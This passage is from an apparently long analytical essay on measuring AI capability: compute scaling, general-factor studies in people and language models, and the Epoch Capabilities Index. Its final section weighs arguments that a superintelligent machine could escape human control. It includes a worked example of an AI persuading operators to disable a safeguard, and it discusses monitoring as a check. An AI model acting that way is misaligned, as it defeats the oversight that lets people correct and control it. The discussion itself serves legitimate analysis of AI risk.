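Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) examine test scores directly in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* They collected data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, with scores adjusted for guessing. They fitted this equation, where y is the share of correct answers and C is training compute in FLOP:

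ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. A score of 80% means odds of 4 to 1. The period effect captures methods that spread through the whole industry. The developer effect captures a company's own methods or data (the "secret sauce"), and the model effect is whatever remains.

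According to the equation, ten times the training compute multiplies the odds of a correct answer by about 2.2. That raises a score of 20% to about 36%, 50% to about 69%, and 80% to about 90%. As in Altman's formula, each tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount, but here it adds to the log-odds of success on one test, not to intelligence.

Across all 809 models, differences in training compute explain 32% of the variation in scores. Release period and developer together explain about another 21%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models, which may differ in specialisation or in how their developers adjusted them after the main training.

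Compute seems much more important for the highest-scoring models. Mertens and colleagues compared the best model of the first period, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, with the best of the last, GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. They attribute 77% of Llama's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. GPT-4.5 used roughly 5,000 times as much compute as Llama. They estimate that this difference alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The actual rise was smaller because GPT-4.5 used its compute less efficiently than its period and developer would suggest.

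The 32% and the 88% don't conflict, because the first is the share of the difference between models that comes from compute, and the second is the share of one model's performance that does. Taxi fares work similarly. If most trips in a city are about the same length, waiting time and tips may explain most of the differences between fares, and distance only a third. Distance could still account for nearly 90% of the fare on an exceptionally long trip.

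### How far to trust the frontier figure

The 77% and 88% shares depend on an arbitrary starting point, like the baseline in Altman's formula. The published coefficients imply that Mertens and colleagues started at about 10¹⁸ FLOP. Starting at 10²¹ would lower them to about 62% and 84%. The change between the two models doesn't depend on the starting point, so it is better evidence that compute mattered.

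But even that result assumes that compute brings the same gain for models of every size. Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to just the larger half of the major developers' models. Among these 61 models, ten times the compute multiplied the odds of a correct answer by only 1.6. With this lower figure, compute explains about two thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 to GPT-4.5. Compute would still be the largest factor, but better methods would explain more of the improvement than they do under the higher estimate.

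The compute figure for GPT-4.5 is an outside estimate, because OpenAI hasn't published one. Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without such estimates, which made DeepSeek V3 the last top model, and compute again made the largest contribution. The contributions they list for this comparison add up to 1.2 in log-odds, but they list a total of 2.5, and the two models' scores imply a total of about 1.8. The check gives limited support to their finding until someone corrects these figures.

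Results were similar on a second test, of difficult mathematics problems, where compute accounted for 73% of the last top model's performance. Mertens and colleagues also left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, because they had no data on inference compute. When they added ten of these models, frontier progress depended less on training compute, though training compute remained the main factor. Their data end in March 2025, before reasoning models became standard among the strongest systems.

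### How fast methods improve

Mertens and colleagues estimate that methods shared across the industry made training 7.5 times as efficient between the first and last periods. A model from early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match the score of a similar model from late 2024. Nearly all of this gain appears by the middle period, so projecting it forward as a steady trend is risky.

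Differences within a single company are even larger. After accounting for compute, release period and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency used its compute 41 times as effectively as one at the 10th percentile. On the mathematics test, the factor was 186. Some of this spread may come from specialisation or errors in the compute figures, so it doesn't necessarily mean that some models learned 41 times as efficiently as others.

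Estimates of yearly progress in efficiency vary widely, mainly because they measure different things. Genewein and colleagues use a factor of about 3 a year, and other estimates are about 6 or between 16 and 60. Low estimates tend to measure the average gain from better training methods, while high ones tend to track the least computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability, whatever reduced it.

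The data from Mertens and colleagues produce almost the same range:

| What is measured | Reduction in compute | Approximate yearly factor |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain from shared methods | 7.5 times | 3.5 |
| Smallest model from a major developer to score 15% | 50 times | At least 6 |
| Smallest model from any developer to score 15% | 8,000 times | At least 50 |

The yearly factors are simple calculations. The first assumes that the gain took about 20 months, from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last. The others assume that the reductions took from January 2023 to March 2025, so the true factors would be higher if the reductions took less time.

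The largest reductions probably overstate progress, because they can leave out computation that went into other models. The 50-fold reduction ends with Nvidia's Minitron 4B, at about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, which is enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens. Nvidia made Minitron by cutting down a 15-billion-parameter model it had already trained, then using the larger model as a teacher. The figure seems to cover only this last stage and leave out the computation used to train the larger model.

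### Computation at the time of the answer

When OpenAI introduced o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, it reported that the model's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose steadily as it used more computation to answer. Computation was plotted on a logarithmic scale, so each equal gain in accuracy took several times as much computation as the one before. More reasoning doesn't always mean more computation in total, though, since GPT-6 Astra's runs on ARC Prize's games cost least at the maximum reasoning setting.

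The simplest way to use inference compute is to try a problem repeatedly. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, and a program can check whether an answer is correct. Ten attempts give it a 40% chance of finding a correct answer, and a hundred give it more than 99%. But if the model has no chance of solving the problem, more attempts don't help. Without a reliable check, it may find the correct answer and fail to recognise it. The benefit of more inference compute therefore depends on what the model has learned and how easy answers are to check.

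The research organisation Epoch AI concluded that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, although it came out about five months later and was generally more capable. In Epoch's view, OpenAI had found that it could gain more by training a smaller model to reason than by building a larger one. GPT-5 is therefore an exception to the rule that models with more training compute are more capable. Computation may still have contributed to its advantage, because GPT-5 could use more compute when answering.

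It is hard to tell whether training compute still predicts ability among the strongest models. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish how much they use, and there seem to be no public estimates for the closed frontier models of 2026.

### Comparing similar and different designs

Training compute explains 32% of the variation in test scores among language models, while brain volume explains about 6% of the variation in IQ among people (the square of the 0.24 correlation). This is partly because brains vary much less in size than models do in training compute. A model at the 95th percentile used 1,321 times as much compute as one at the 5th, while few healthy adults have a brain even twice as large as another's. According to the equation for all 809 models, doubling compute would raise a score of 50% only to about 56%, and other influences could easily hide a difference that small.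 Computation could therefore be essential to human thought even though brain volume correlates only weakly with IQ.

A trend among similar systems can fail badly when extended to a different kind of system. Suppose the standard deviation of human brain volume is about a tenth of the average. A brain three times the average size, which is about as large as an elephant's, is then 20 standard deviations above the average. At 3.6 IQ points per standard deviation, the trend predicts an IQ of 172. But the trend comes from human brains, which all share the same basic plan, so it can't reliably predict an elephant's intelligence.

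A comparison between a person and a language model has the same problem. Training Llama 2 70B took about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, almost exactly what a brain performs in 25 years if it runs at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Yet neither is better at everything. A typical 25-year-old can cook a meal, look after a child and learn a new job, none of which Llama could do, while Llama could write passable text on far more subjects.

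## Whether mental abilities rise and fall together

A typical 25-year-old and Llama 2 70B each have abilities that the other lacks. Among people, however, someone who does well on one mental test tends to do well on others. If the same is true of all minds, how we weight different abilities matters less, and Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case against a single scale is weaker.

### Extracting a general factor

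To look for a general factor, a researcher starts with a table of scores, with a row for each test-taker and a column for each test. She calculates the correlation between every pair of tests, then looks for one hidden score per test-taker that would account for these correlations. A test's correlation with the hidden score is called its loading. If two tests have only the hidden score in common, the correlation between them equals the product of their loadings.

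*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) reports correlations among 12 tests across 591 language models. Three of the tests cover arithmetic word problems, mathematics and completing ambiguous sentences. The correlation is 0.80 between word problems and mathematics, 0.69 between word problems and sentences, and 0.73 between mathematics and sentences. Multiplying the two correlations that involve word problems and dividing by the third gives the square of the word-problem loading, 0.80 × 0.69 / 0.73 = 0.76. The other two loadings can be calculated the same way.

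| Test | Loading | Share of variance the factor accounts for |
|---|---|---|
| Word problems | 0.87 | 76% |
| Mathematics | 0.92 | 85% |
| Ambiguous sentences | 0.79 | 63% |

On average, the factor accounts for about 74% of the variance in the three tests. But three loadings can reproduce almost any three positive correlations, so only a fourth test can show whether one factor is enough. One such test is Hellaswag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of a scene. Its correlations with word problems (0.58) and mathematics (0.61) both imply a loading of about 0.66. If one factor were enough, Hellaswag would correlate with ambiguous sentences at about 0.53, but the actual correlation is 0.95. These two tests must therefore share something besides the general factor, even though that factor is large.

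Many studies use a related method, principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of test scores that captures the most variance. If k tests all correlate at r, this first component captures (1 + (k − 1)r)/k of the variance. With four uncorrelated tests, it still captures 25%. Percentages from studies with only a few tests therefore overstate how closely the abilities are related.

### The general factor in people

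According to the reviews that Ilić and Gignac cite, people's scores on different mental tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average, and the general factor, g, accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) notes that different sets of tests give nearly the same g, with correlations above 0.95 in one comparison, and that g strongly predicts job performance, education and health. Broad abilities, such as reasoning about new problems, and the narrower skills within them account for much of the remaining variance.

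If scores follow a bell curve and every pair of tests correlates at 0.5, the chance that one of two random people beats the other on all of k tests is 2/(k + 1). With twenty tests, that is about one in ten, compared with about one in 500,000 if the tests were unrelated. Correlations among people's abilities therefore make it much more common for one person to beat another on every test, but in about nine pairs out of ten, each person is still better on at least one.

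### Explanations of g

Charles Spearman, the psychologist who reported the pattern in 1904, thought that every test draws on one capacity, which he called mental energy. Later researchers proposed that this capacity is the brain's processing speed, its efficiency or a particular network of regions. Speed is a doubtful candidate because the benefits of speed training don't carry over to other tasks.

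Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 that tests can correlate without any general capacity. Suppose the mind has 1,000 small, unrelated abilities and each test draws on a random half of them. Any two tests then share about 250 of the 500 abilities each uses, so their scores correlate at about 0.5. People who are strong in many of these abilities tend to do well on most tests, although no single ability is responsible.

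Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed in 2006 that abilities strengthen one another as a child develops. A good memory helps her learn words, for example, and a large vocabulary gives her more ways to remember things. In a simplified version with two abilities, each ends up at its own natural limit plus a quarter of the other ability's final level:

x₁ = K₁ + x₂/4 and x₂ = K₂ + x₁/4

Even if the natural limits K₁ and K₂ are unrelated and vary equally between children, the final abilities x₁ and x₂ correlate at 0.47.

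All three explanations can produce the correlations that psychologists observe, so adult test scores alone can't show which is right. They differ about what would happen if someone improved one ability. If Thomson is right, other abilities would improve only where they overlap with it. If van der Maas is right, the benefit could spread to other abilities over years of development. If Spearman is right, practising one test wouldn't necessarily help with the others, but raising the underlying capacity would. Krakauer therefore separates psychometric g, which is a statistical summary of the correlations, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them. The evidence for psychometric g is very strong, but it doesn't establish that psychological g exists.

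### The general factor in other animals

Researchers have also reported general factors in mice, orangutans, dogs and deer by testing individuals within each species. The factor seems to be much weaker than in people. In 2020, Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' test results and found an average of about 0.19.

Principal component analysis can hide this weakness. If five tests all correlate at 0.19, the first component captures 35% of the variance, which sounds close to the usual human figure. If they all correlated at 0.475, the middle of the human range, it would capture 58%.

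Animal tests are also often unreliable, since an animal may do badly because it is frightened or not hungry enough to want the reward. This weakens the measured correlations between tests. If half the variance in each test were random error, a true correlation of 0.38 would be measured as 0.19. So animals may have a stronger general factor than their scores suggest. But even a strong factor that ranks mice against other mice gives no way to rank a mouse against a parrot.

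### General factors in language models

Researchers can apply the same methods to AI by treating each model as a test-taker. Ilić and Gignac found that all their tests correlated positively, with an average correlation of 0.73, and that a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variance. Both figures are higher than in people, but differences between the tests explain part of the gap. Among tests with at most 52 questions, the average correlation was 0.63. People's scores on verbal tests correlate at 0.55 to 0.60, and those tests are more like the ones given to models than a full human battery is.

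Ilić and Gignac's sample also has less variety than its size suggests. They started with 3,862 models from a public website and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They got similar results with larger samples, but many of the 591 are probably still closely related, because developers often adapt the same few base models. The three tests of specialised knowledge are also nearly interchangeable, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99.

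Other studies have found between one and three factors. Burnell and colleagues examined 29 models in 2023 and found three, for reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) gives the average correlation in that study as 0.56. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, 2024) analysed about 100 public models and found that three components captured about 97% of the variation in their abilities. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) found a single factor in a newer sample.

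Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which covers the widest range of tests, reports that the first component captured about half the variance in scores. A second, borderline component favoured models that are good at long computer tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, hence "Claudiness".

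| Study | Models | Tests | General factor or first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% of variance |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Up to 39 | About half |

The percentages are not directly comparable. Krakauer's is high partly because he used only five tests, and Epoch had to estimate many missing scores, which could have raised or lowered its figure. *ADELE technical blog* attributes the disagreement about the number of factors to changing populations of models and to test sets that cover too little of what minds can do.

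A separate analysis by Epoch AI compared how different tests rank the same models. The median correlation between rankings was 0.73. It was 0.79 for tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and 0.68 for tests in different categories. So tests of different skills also tend to rank models similarly, though some pairs of tests had only five models in common.

### Whether the factor is breaking up

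Krakauer argues that the general factor in AI models is getting weaker. On four tests, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% among those from the next six months, and 64% among later models, when reasoning models appeared. The last group contains only four models, which Krakauer accepts is too few to confirm a second factor.

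He also removed the first component from the scores on five tests and found that 7 of the 10 correlations between the remainders were negative, with an average of −0.24. He sees this as evidence of specialisation beneath the general factor. But if the five tests are equally related, removing the component is enough to produce an average of −0.25. It amounts to subtracting each model's average from its five scores, which leaves remainders that add up to zero, so a model that is above its average on one test must be below it on at least one other.

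The pattern of the remaining correlations is better evidence of specialisation. Competition mathematics and graduate-level science still correlated positively, at 0.59, and so did school arithmetic and programming, at 0.53. Nineteen models is a small sample for such detailed conclusions, though, and the correlation between competition mathematics and science was much weaker among the later models than the earlier ones.

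### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A general factor makes it reasonable to try to place all models on one line. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) does this with results from 41 tests, Epoch AI explains, although few models have taken all of them. It uses the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which gives each model a capability C and each test a difficulty D and a slope s:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

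A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as capability increases.

Suppose two tests both have a slope of 0.1, and one model scores 73% on the first and 27% on the second. Its capability must be 10 points above the first test's difficulty and 10 points below the second's, so the second test is 20 points harder. If another model scores 50% on the first test and a third model scores 50% on the second, the third model's capability is 20 points higher, even though those two models have no test in common. The real calculation fits all models and tests together and uses no information about release dates or training compute.

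Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 130 and GPT-5 to 150, so its zero point and unit size are arbitrary. In Stevens's terms, it is meant to be an interval scale. GPT-4, from March 2023, scored about 126. Lee reports scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra, 164 for Claude Fable 5.1 and 162 for GPT-5.6 Sol in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, seem to have taken the top two places since.

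A lead of a few points can be within the margin of error. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.6 Sol a 90% interval of about 159 to 164. The best score in its figures has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. A test that has become too easy is also less informative. *A benchmark is a sensor* presents a simplified model in which an AI that scores 50% on a very hard mathematics test is rated at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while one that scores 95% is rated at 176, give or take 4.

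Epoch says that, in theory, a rise from 100 to 110 on its index is as impressive as one from 140 to 150. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that this equality comes from modelling assumptions, as it does with IQ. This seems right, because someone could stretch part of the scale, change the formula to match and still predict the same test scores. Stretching the scale would keep the models in the same order, so the index is better for ranking models than for measuring how much one exceeds another.

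### Uneven abilities in 2026

A model's overall score can hide large differences between its abilities. Lee reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on mathematics but 164 on software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167, even though Astra has the higher overall score. Epoch also warns that specialised models may get low scores. DeepSeek Coder 33B, built for programming, has an ECI of about 96, slightly below that of the general-purpose Llama 2-7B, which has about a fifth as many parameters.

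The gaps can be much larger on individual tests. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives these scores:

| Task | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 69.9% | 65.5% | 61.2% |
| Business workflows | 51.4% | 41.4% | 53.9% |
| Controlling a simulated two-arm robot | 64.9% | 29.8% | Not given |

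Fable scores higher than Astra at programming, business workflows and robotics, but Gemini is better than Fable at business workflows. Astra is close to Fable at programming but gets less than half of Fable's score at robotics, so a programming score would be a poor guide to how well a model controls a robot.

Even a model that leads overall can be weak in an important area. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, but the paper calls it bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in July that AI systems struggled to learn from experience in a complex board game. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's work, and none met Epoch's standard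 for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (thezvi) reports that Ethan Mollick, a professor who writes about AI, calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI".

These examples are consistent with the factor studies, because a model's abilities can be uneven even when test scores correlate strongly across models. If twenty tests all correlated at 0.73 with each other and two models were picked at random, one would beat the other on every test only about 28% of the time.

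### Scoring each ability separately

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To measure progress towards AGI, it scores AI systems separately on ten broad abilities from a standard psychological theory of human intelligence, each worth up to 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total and GPT-5 scored 57%.

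GPT-5 scored higher than GPT-4 on seven of the ten abilities and the same on the other three. But it got full marks on two abilities and zero on another, which its total score of 57% doesn't show. The factor studies may make models look more uniform than they are, because they mostly use tests that models can take as written questions. None of Ilić and Gignac's tests measured spatial ability, for example.

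Equal weights are open to dispute here, as in any other total, but they don't affect what counts as AGI, because under any weights a system needs full marks on all ten abilities to reach 100%. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) supports fixing the list in advance so that a system can't pass by doing well on a favourable selection of abilities. It also notes that the definition leaves out the ability to act independently.

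The score is less useful for measuring superintelligence. An AI far better than any person at nine abilities but lacking the tenth would get at most 90%. An AI that greatly exceeded people at all ten would get 100%, the same as one that only matched them.

### What a common factor leaves open

Abilities can rise together across models because developers tend to train newer models with more compute and better data, which can improve many abilities at once. Similarly, countries that win many Olympic medals in swimming also tend to win many in cycling, mostly because they are large or rich. This correlation doesn't show that swimming and cycling are the same skill.

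Krakauer tested part of this explanation by removing the average improvement over time from each test's scores. The first component then captured 77% of the variance instead of 90%, so progress over time explains some of the factor but not most of it. But his adjustment doesn't remove differences between models released at the same time, such as how much money their developers had. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the number of parameters correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, which corresponds to about 29% of its variance.

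Epoch describes two possible explanations, a "deep" world and a "contingent" world. In the deep world, models have one underlying ability, and improving it makes them better at everything. In the contingent world, developers have to work on each ability separately, and they pay to improve all of them because customers want them all. Test scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch takes Claudiness as slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on programming and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics. However, Anthropic says Fable 5.2 got much better at controlling robots, even on tasks it had never explicitly trained the model to do. That would support the deep world, but it is a developer's claim about its own product, and training on related tasks could have helped.

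A general factor also describes how abilities vary together across a population, not the mechanism inside any one member. If we replaced every model with copies of a single model, their scores wouldn't differ and there would be no factor, yet that model would be as capable as before. So a strong factor doesn't show that a single system contains an adjustable quantity of intelligence, or that a machine that makes itself better at programming will also get better at persuasion.

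Even if one factor is found among people and another among models, the two groups can be placed on the same scale only if tests have the same order of difficulty for both. Suppose that, for models, a university physics test has a difficulty of 140 and a board game has a difficulty of 160, both with a slope of 0.1. A person who scores 10% on the physics test and 90% on the game would have a capability of 118 based on the physics test and 182 based on the game. No single capability fits both results, and the average of the two would predict neither.

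### Prediction without a mechanism

Someone could reply that these objections don't matter if a ranking only has to predict what agents can do. There is good evidence that rankings of models do this. Ruan used results on simpler tests to predict accurately how well models such as GPT-4 would perform as agents on tasks with many steps. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* used its capability scores to predict the length of the tasks models can complete. In a blog post of the same name, chrisg777 reports that single tests were generally worse predictors than the combined score, and typically accounted for 62% of the variance. Likewise, an employer can use g to predict job performance without knowing whether Spearman or Thomson was right.

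This reply justifies using a single scale to compare systems of the same kind, as long as nobody expects it to predict every ability equally well. It gives less support to forecasts about a superintelligence, which might have a different design and would by definition lie far outside the range of the data. The cause of the correlations also matters when someone changes a system. If a developer put all its resources into making a model better at mathematics, the model's mathematics score would still predict its other abilities in Epoch's deep world, but not in the contingent world.

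## Whether the most intelligent agent would escape human control

Test scores can rank AI models, but an agent at the top of a ranking is not necessarily in charge. The best chess player in a country rarely governs it. To conclude that a superintelligent machine would escape human control, one needs an argument like this:

1. A machine could outperform people in virtually all domains.
2. These domains include strategy, persuasion and scientific research.
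3. In a conflict, the better planner tends to win.
4. The machine's aims may differ from ours enough to cause a conflict.
5. People would therefore not be in control.

Premises qualified by "tends to" and "may" support only the conclusion that people might lose control. For example, someone who thinks a conflict has a 50% chance of happening, and that the machine would have an 80% chance of winning it, should put the risk of losing control at 40%.

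The argument that a machine would escape human control requires only that it be better than people at whatever decides conflicts. It doesn't require a single scale of intelligence, or that the machine be better at everything. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, gives the example of chimpanzees, whose short-term memory is probably better than ours but doesn't protect them from us. Being the most intelligent agent isn't enough by itself, because that agent might be only slightly ahead of people or have rivals that are nearly as capable.

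### Where the premises come from

In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), Turing predicted that once machines could think, they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers". He expected them to take control at some stage, because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He gave no reason to think their aims would conflict with ours.

Good (1959) thought that the machines' aims would decide the outcome. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, he wrote that machines that design better machines could bring either a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give them the aim of serving human beings. He later expressed the same concern by adding the proviso that the first ultraintelligent machine must be "docile".

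Bostrom's orthogonality thesis gives a reason to doubt that such aims would come automatically with intelligence. It holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit on what it ultimately wants, so a brilliant machine and a dim one could in principle have the same goal, whether kind, cruel or pointless. Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver. The thesis is about what is possible, so it doesn't show that harmful aims are likely.

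In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that harmful aims are likely because developers train AI systems to behave in certain ways but can't choose the aims that result. They compare this to evolution, which gave people a taste for energy-rich food. People later invented calorie-free sweeteners to satisfy that taste. They also think we can predict who would win a conflict without predicting how, just as a beginner can be sure of losing to a strong chess program without knowing its moves.

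### Gorillas and people

Stuart Russell calls the difficulty of keeping power over more intelligent machines the gorilla problem. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* (2024) quotes his book *Human Compatible*, where he observes that the ancestors of gorillas accidentally gave rise to the human lineage, and that gorillas now have no future beyond what people allow. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) notes that people are physically weaker than many of the animals whose survival depends on them, so strength can't explain people's power over those animals. It also quotes the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton's remark that less intelligent things don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

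Control by the less knowledgeable has a better record within our own species. Elected politicians command generals and physicists who know far more than they do about war and bombs. But a physicist who wanted to seize power would need help from many other people, and she is not far ahead of them in most respects. A machine might not need that help, and it might be far ahead of people in most respects.

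Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) lists several weaknesses in a version of the argument that uses chimpanzees. People's control over other species is limited. They struggle to get rid of rats, for example. It is also debatable whether intelligence, even together with culture and technology, best explains the control people do have. Most importantly, people can shape many aspects of the machines they build, whereas chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution.

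This last difference matters, but how much it helps depends on how well developers can shape a machine's aims. *Generative AI in Cybersecurity* describes disaster as a combination of three conditions: a machine is at least as capable as the smartest person in every domain, its goal conflicts with what almost everyone wants, and it resists correction or shutdown. Gorillas could not prevent any of the equivalent conditions, but developers can work on all three.

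### Whether intelligence brings power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that arguments like these confuse intelligence with power. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and argue that people get it mainly from technology. People today have much the same brains as their ancestors 50,000 years ago, who could not have dammed a large river or eradicated smallpox. Since AI is also a technology, they expect it to increase people's power too, so a rogue machine would face people with AI tools of their own.

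They also think control doesn't require machines to share our values. To limit what a failing or hostile system can do, engineers already use monitoring, audits, restricted permissions and circuit breakers that cut it off.

One reply is that technology itself comes from intelligence. Chimpanzees have had as much time as people to invent dams and vaccines, but they haven't. A machine could also start by learning what people already know. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, expects all general-purpose AI systems to have access to the knowledge and skills of the whole human race.

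Building technology takes more than knowledge. Someone who knows how to build a dam still needs concrete, workers and permission. A machine with superhuman knowledge would have to get such things from people or take them, which would give people time and opportunities to stop it. They would have less time if many robots and automated factories already existed.

Whether AI tools would protect people depends partly on how capable the tools have to be. If a much simpler program can reliably detect misbehaviour, people can use it to supervise a superintelligence. If only another superintelligence can detect it, people have to control that one first.

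Russell defines power differently, as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. This makes power relative to opponents. AI could make everyone more powerful at once under Narayanan and Kapoor's definition, but under Russell's, people could become much better at modifying their environment and still lose power to a machine that improved faster.

### Chess with fewer pieces

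Chess at odds, in which the stronger player starts with a handicap, gives a rough idea of how far better planning can make up for fewer resources. In 2016, the chess program Komodo played four games against Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, and gave him a small advantage in each, such as an extra pawn or several free moves. Komodo won one game and drew the other three. In 2020, Komodo played six games against the grandmaster David Smerdon, starting each without one of its knights, and lost the match 5–1.

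A knight is conventionally worth three pawns, and a full set of pieces without the king is worth 39, so Komodo started with about 8% less material. On equal terms, it was far stronger than any person. The ratings in Gwern Branwen's essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* imply that Komodo's 2016 version would have scored about 94% against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. A modest difference in resources was enough to outweigh a very large difference in skill.

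Newer programs have done better. Versions of Leela Chess Zero trained specifically for odds games have beaten grandmasters in fast games despite starting without a knight. An ordinary chess program picks the moves that work best against strong replies, so when it is far behind it may choose moves that only lose slowly. A program trained for odds can learn to keep the position complicated, where people make more mistakes. The size of the handicap that skill can overcome therefore depends on the kind of skill, and knowing an opponent's weaknesses may help more than playing perfectly. But no amount of skill can force checkmate with a lone king.

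In a real conflict, unlike in chess, a machine could gain resources by trading, stealing or recruiting allies. People could also gain an advantage by cutting off its electricity.

### Persuasion

A machine with few resources could try to persuade people to give it more. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests.

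In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a June 2026 preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations. This is good evidence that a machine can surpass people at persuasion without being superintelligent. It doesn't refute Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, because people who donate to a good cause don't usually think they are acting against their own interests. An engineer whose job is to protect a safeguard might be much harder to persuade.

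The damage from persuasion also depends on how people organise themselves. Suppose a machine has a 2% chance of persuading any given operator to disable a safeguard. If any of 100 operators can do so alone, the machine has an 87% chance of persuading at least one. If the operators work in 50 pairs and both members have to agree, the chance of persuading both members of at least one pair is about 2%. These figures assume that the operators decide independently, which a persuasive machine would try to prevent.

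### The limits of foresight

Planning requires prediction, and some things are very hard to predict. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) quotes an argument by Lawrence that uncertainty accumulates as one looks further ahead, until more computation no longer helps. Lawrence concludes there is probably a limit to how intelligent any entity can be.

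Weather is the standard example of how measurement errors limit prediction. If the errors in a forecast double every two days, and the forecast becomes useless once they have grown a thousandfold, it lasts about 20 days. Even for a superintelligence, measurements ten times as accurate would add less than a week, and doubling the forecast's range would take measurements a thousand times as accurate.

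Sotala accepts such limits but doubts that people are close to them. His main evidence comes from a forecasting tournament run by the psychologist Philip Tetlock and his colleagues, with questions such as whether Greece would leave the European Union by a certain date. The best participants, known as superforecasters, had an average Brier score of 0.25 at the end of the first year, compared with 0.37 for the others. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.5. Someone who always gave the right answer a probability of about 65% would score 0.25, and at about 57% they would score 0.37. The superforecasters were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

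These results show that ordinary forecasters are well short of the limit, but they don't show how far the limit is above the superforecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events. In an earlier study by Tetlock, experts' long-term political forecasts were no more accurate than those of people who just read newspapers.

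Sotala suspects there is room for improvement because people can keep track of so little at once. According to the psychologist Gary Klein, people's mental simulations usually involve about three causes and six steps, while computer models can have thousands of variables. The extra variables help only if someone can measure them and knows how they interact. Sotala adds that better knowledge can make a field more predictable, as happened when meteorology replaced guesswork about the weather.

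Limits on prediction also matter less to an agent that can act. Branwen quotes a remark attributed to the mathematician John von Neumann, that we will predict stable processes and control unstable ones. A driver can't predict every gust of wind on a long journey, but she can correct the steering after each one. A machine could likewise manage without a detailed long-term forecast if it reacted faster than people.

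### Small advantages and hard problems

Another argument for a limit comes from computational complexity, the study of how quickly the work grows as a problem gets larger. A salesman who wants the shortest round trip through 10 cities has 181,440 routes to compare, and with 20 cities he has about 6 × 10¹⁶. If planning against people is like this, a machine with a million times our computing power could handle only slightly larger problems. The writer Ramez Naam makes a similar argument against an explosion of machine intelligence.

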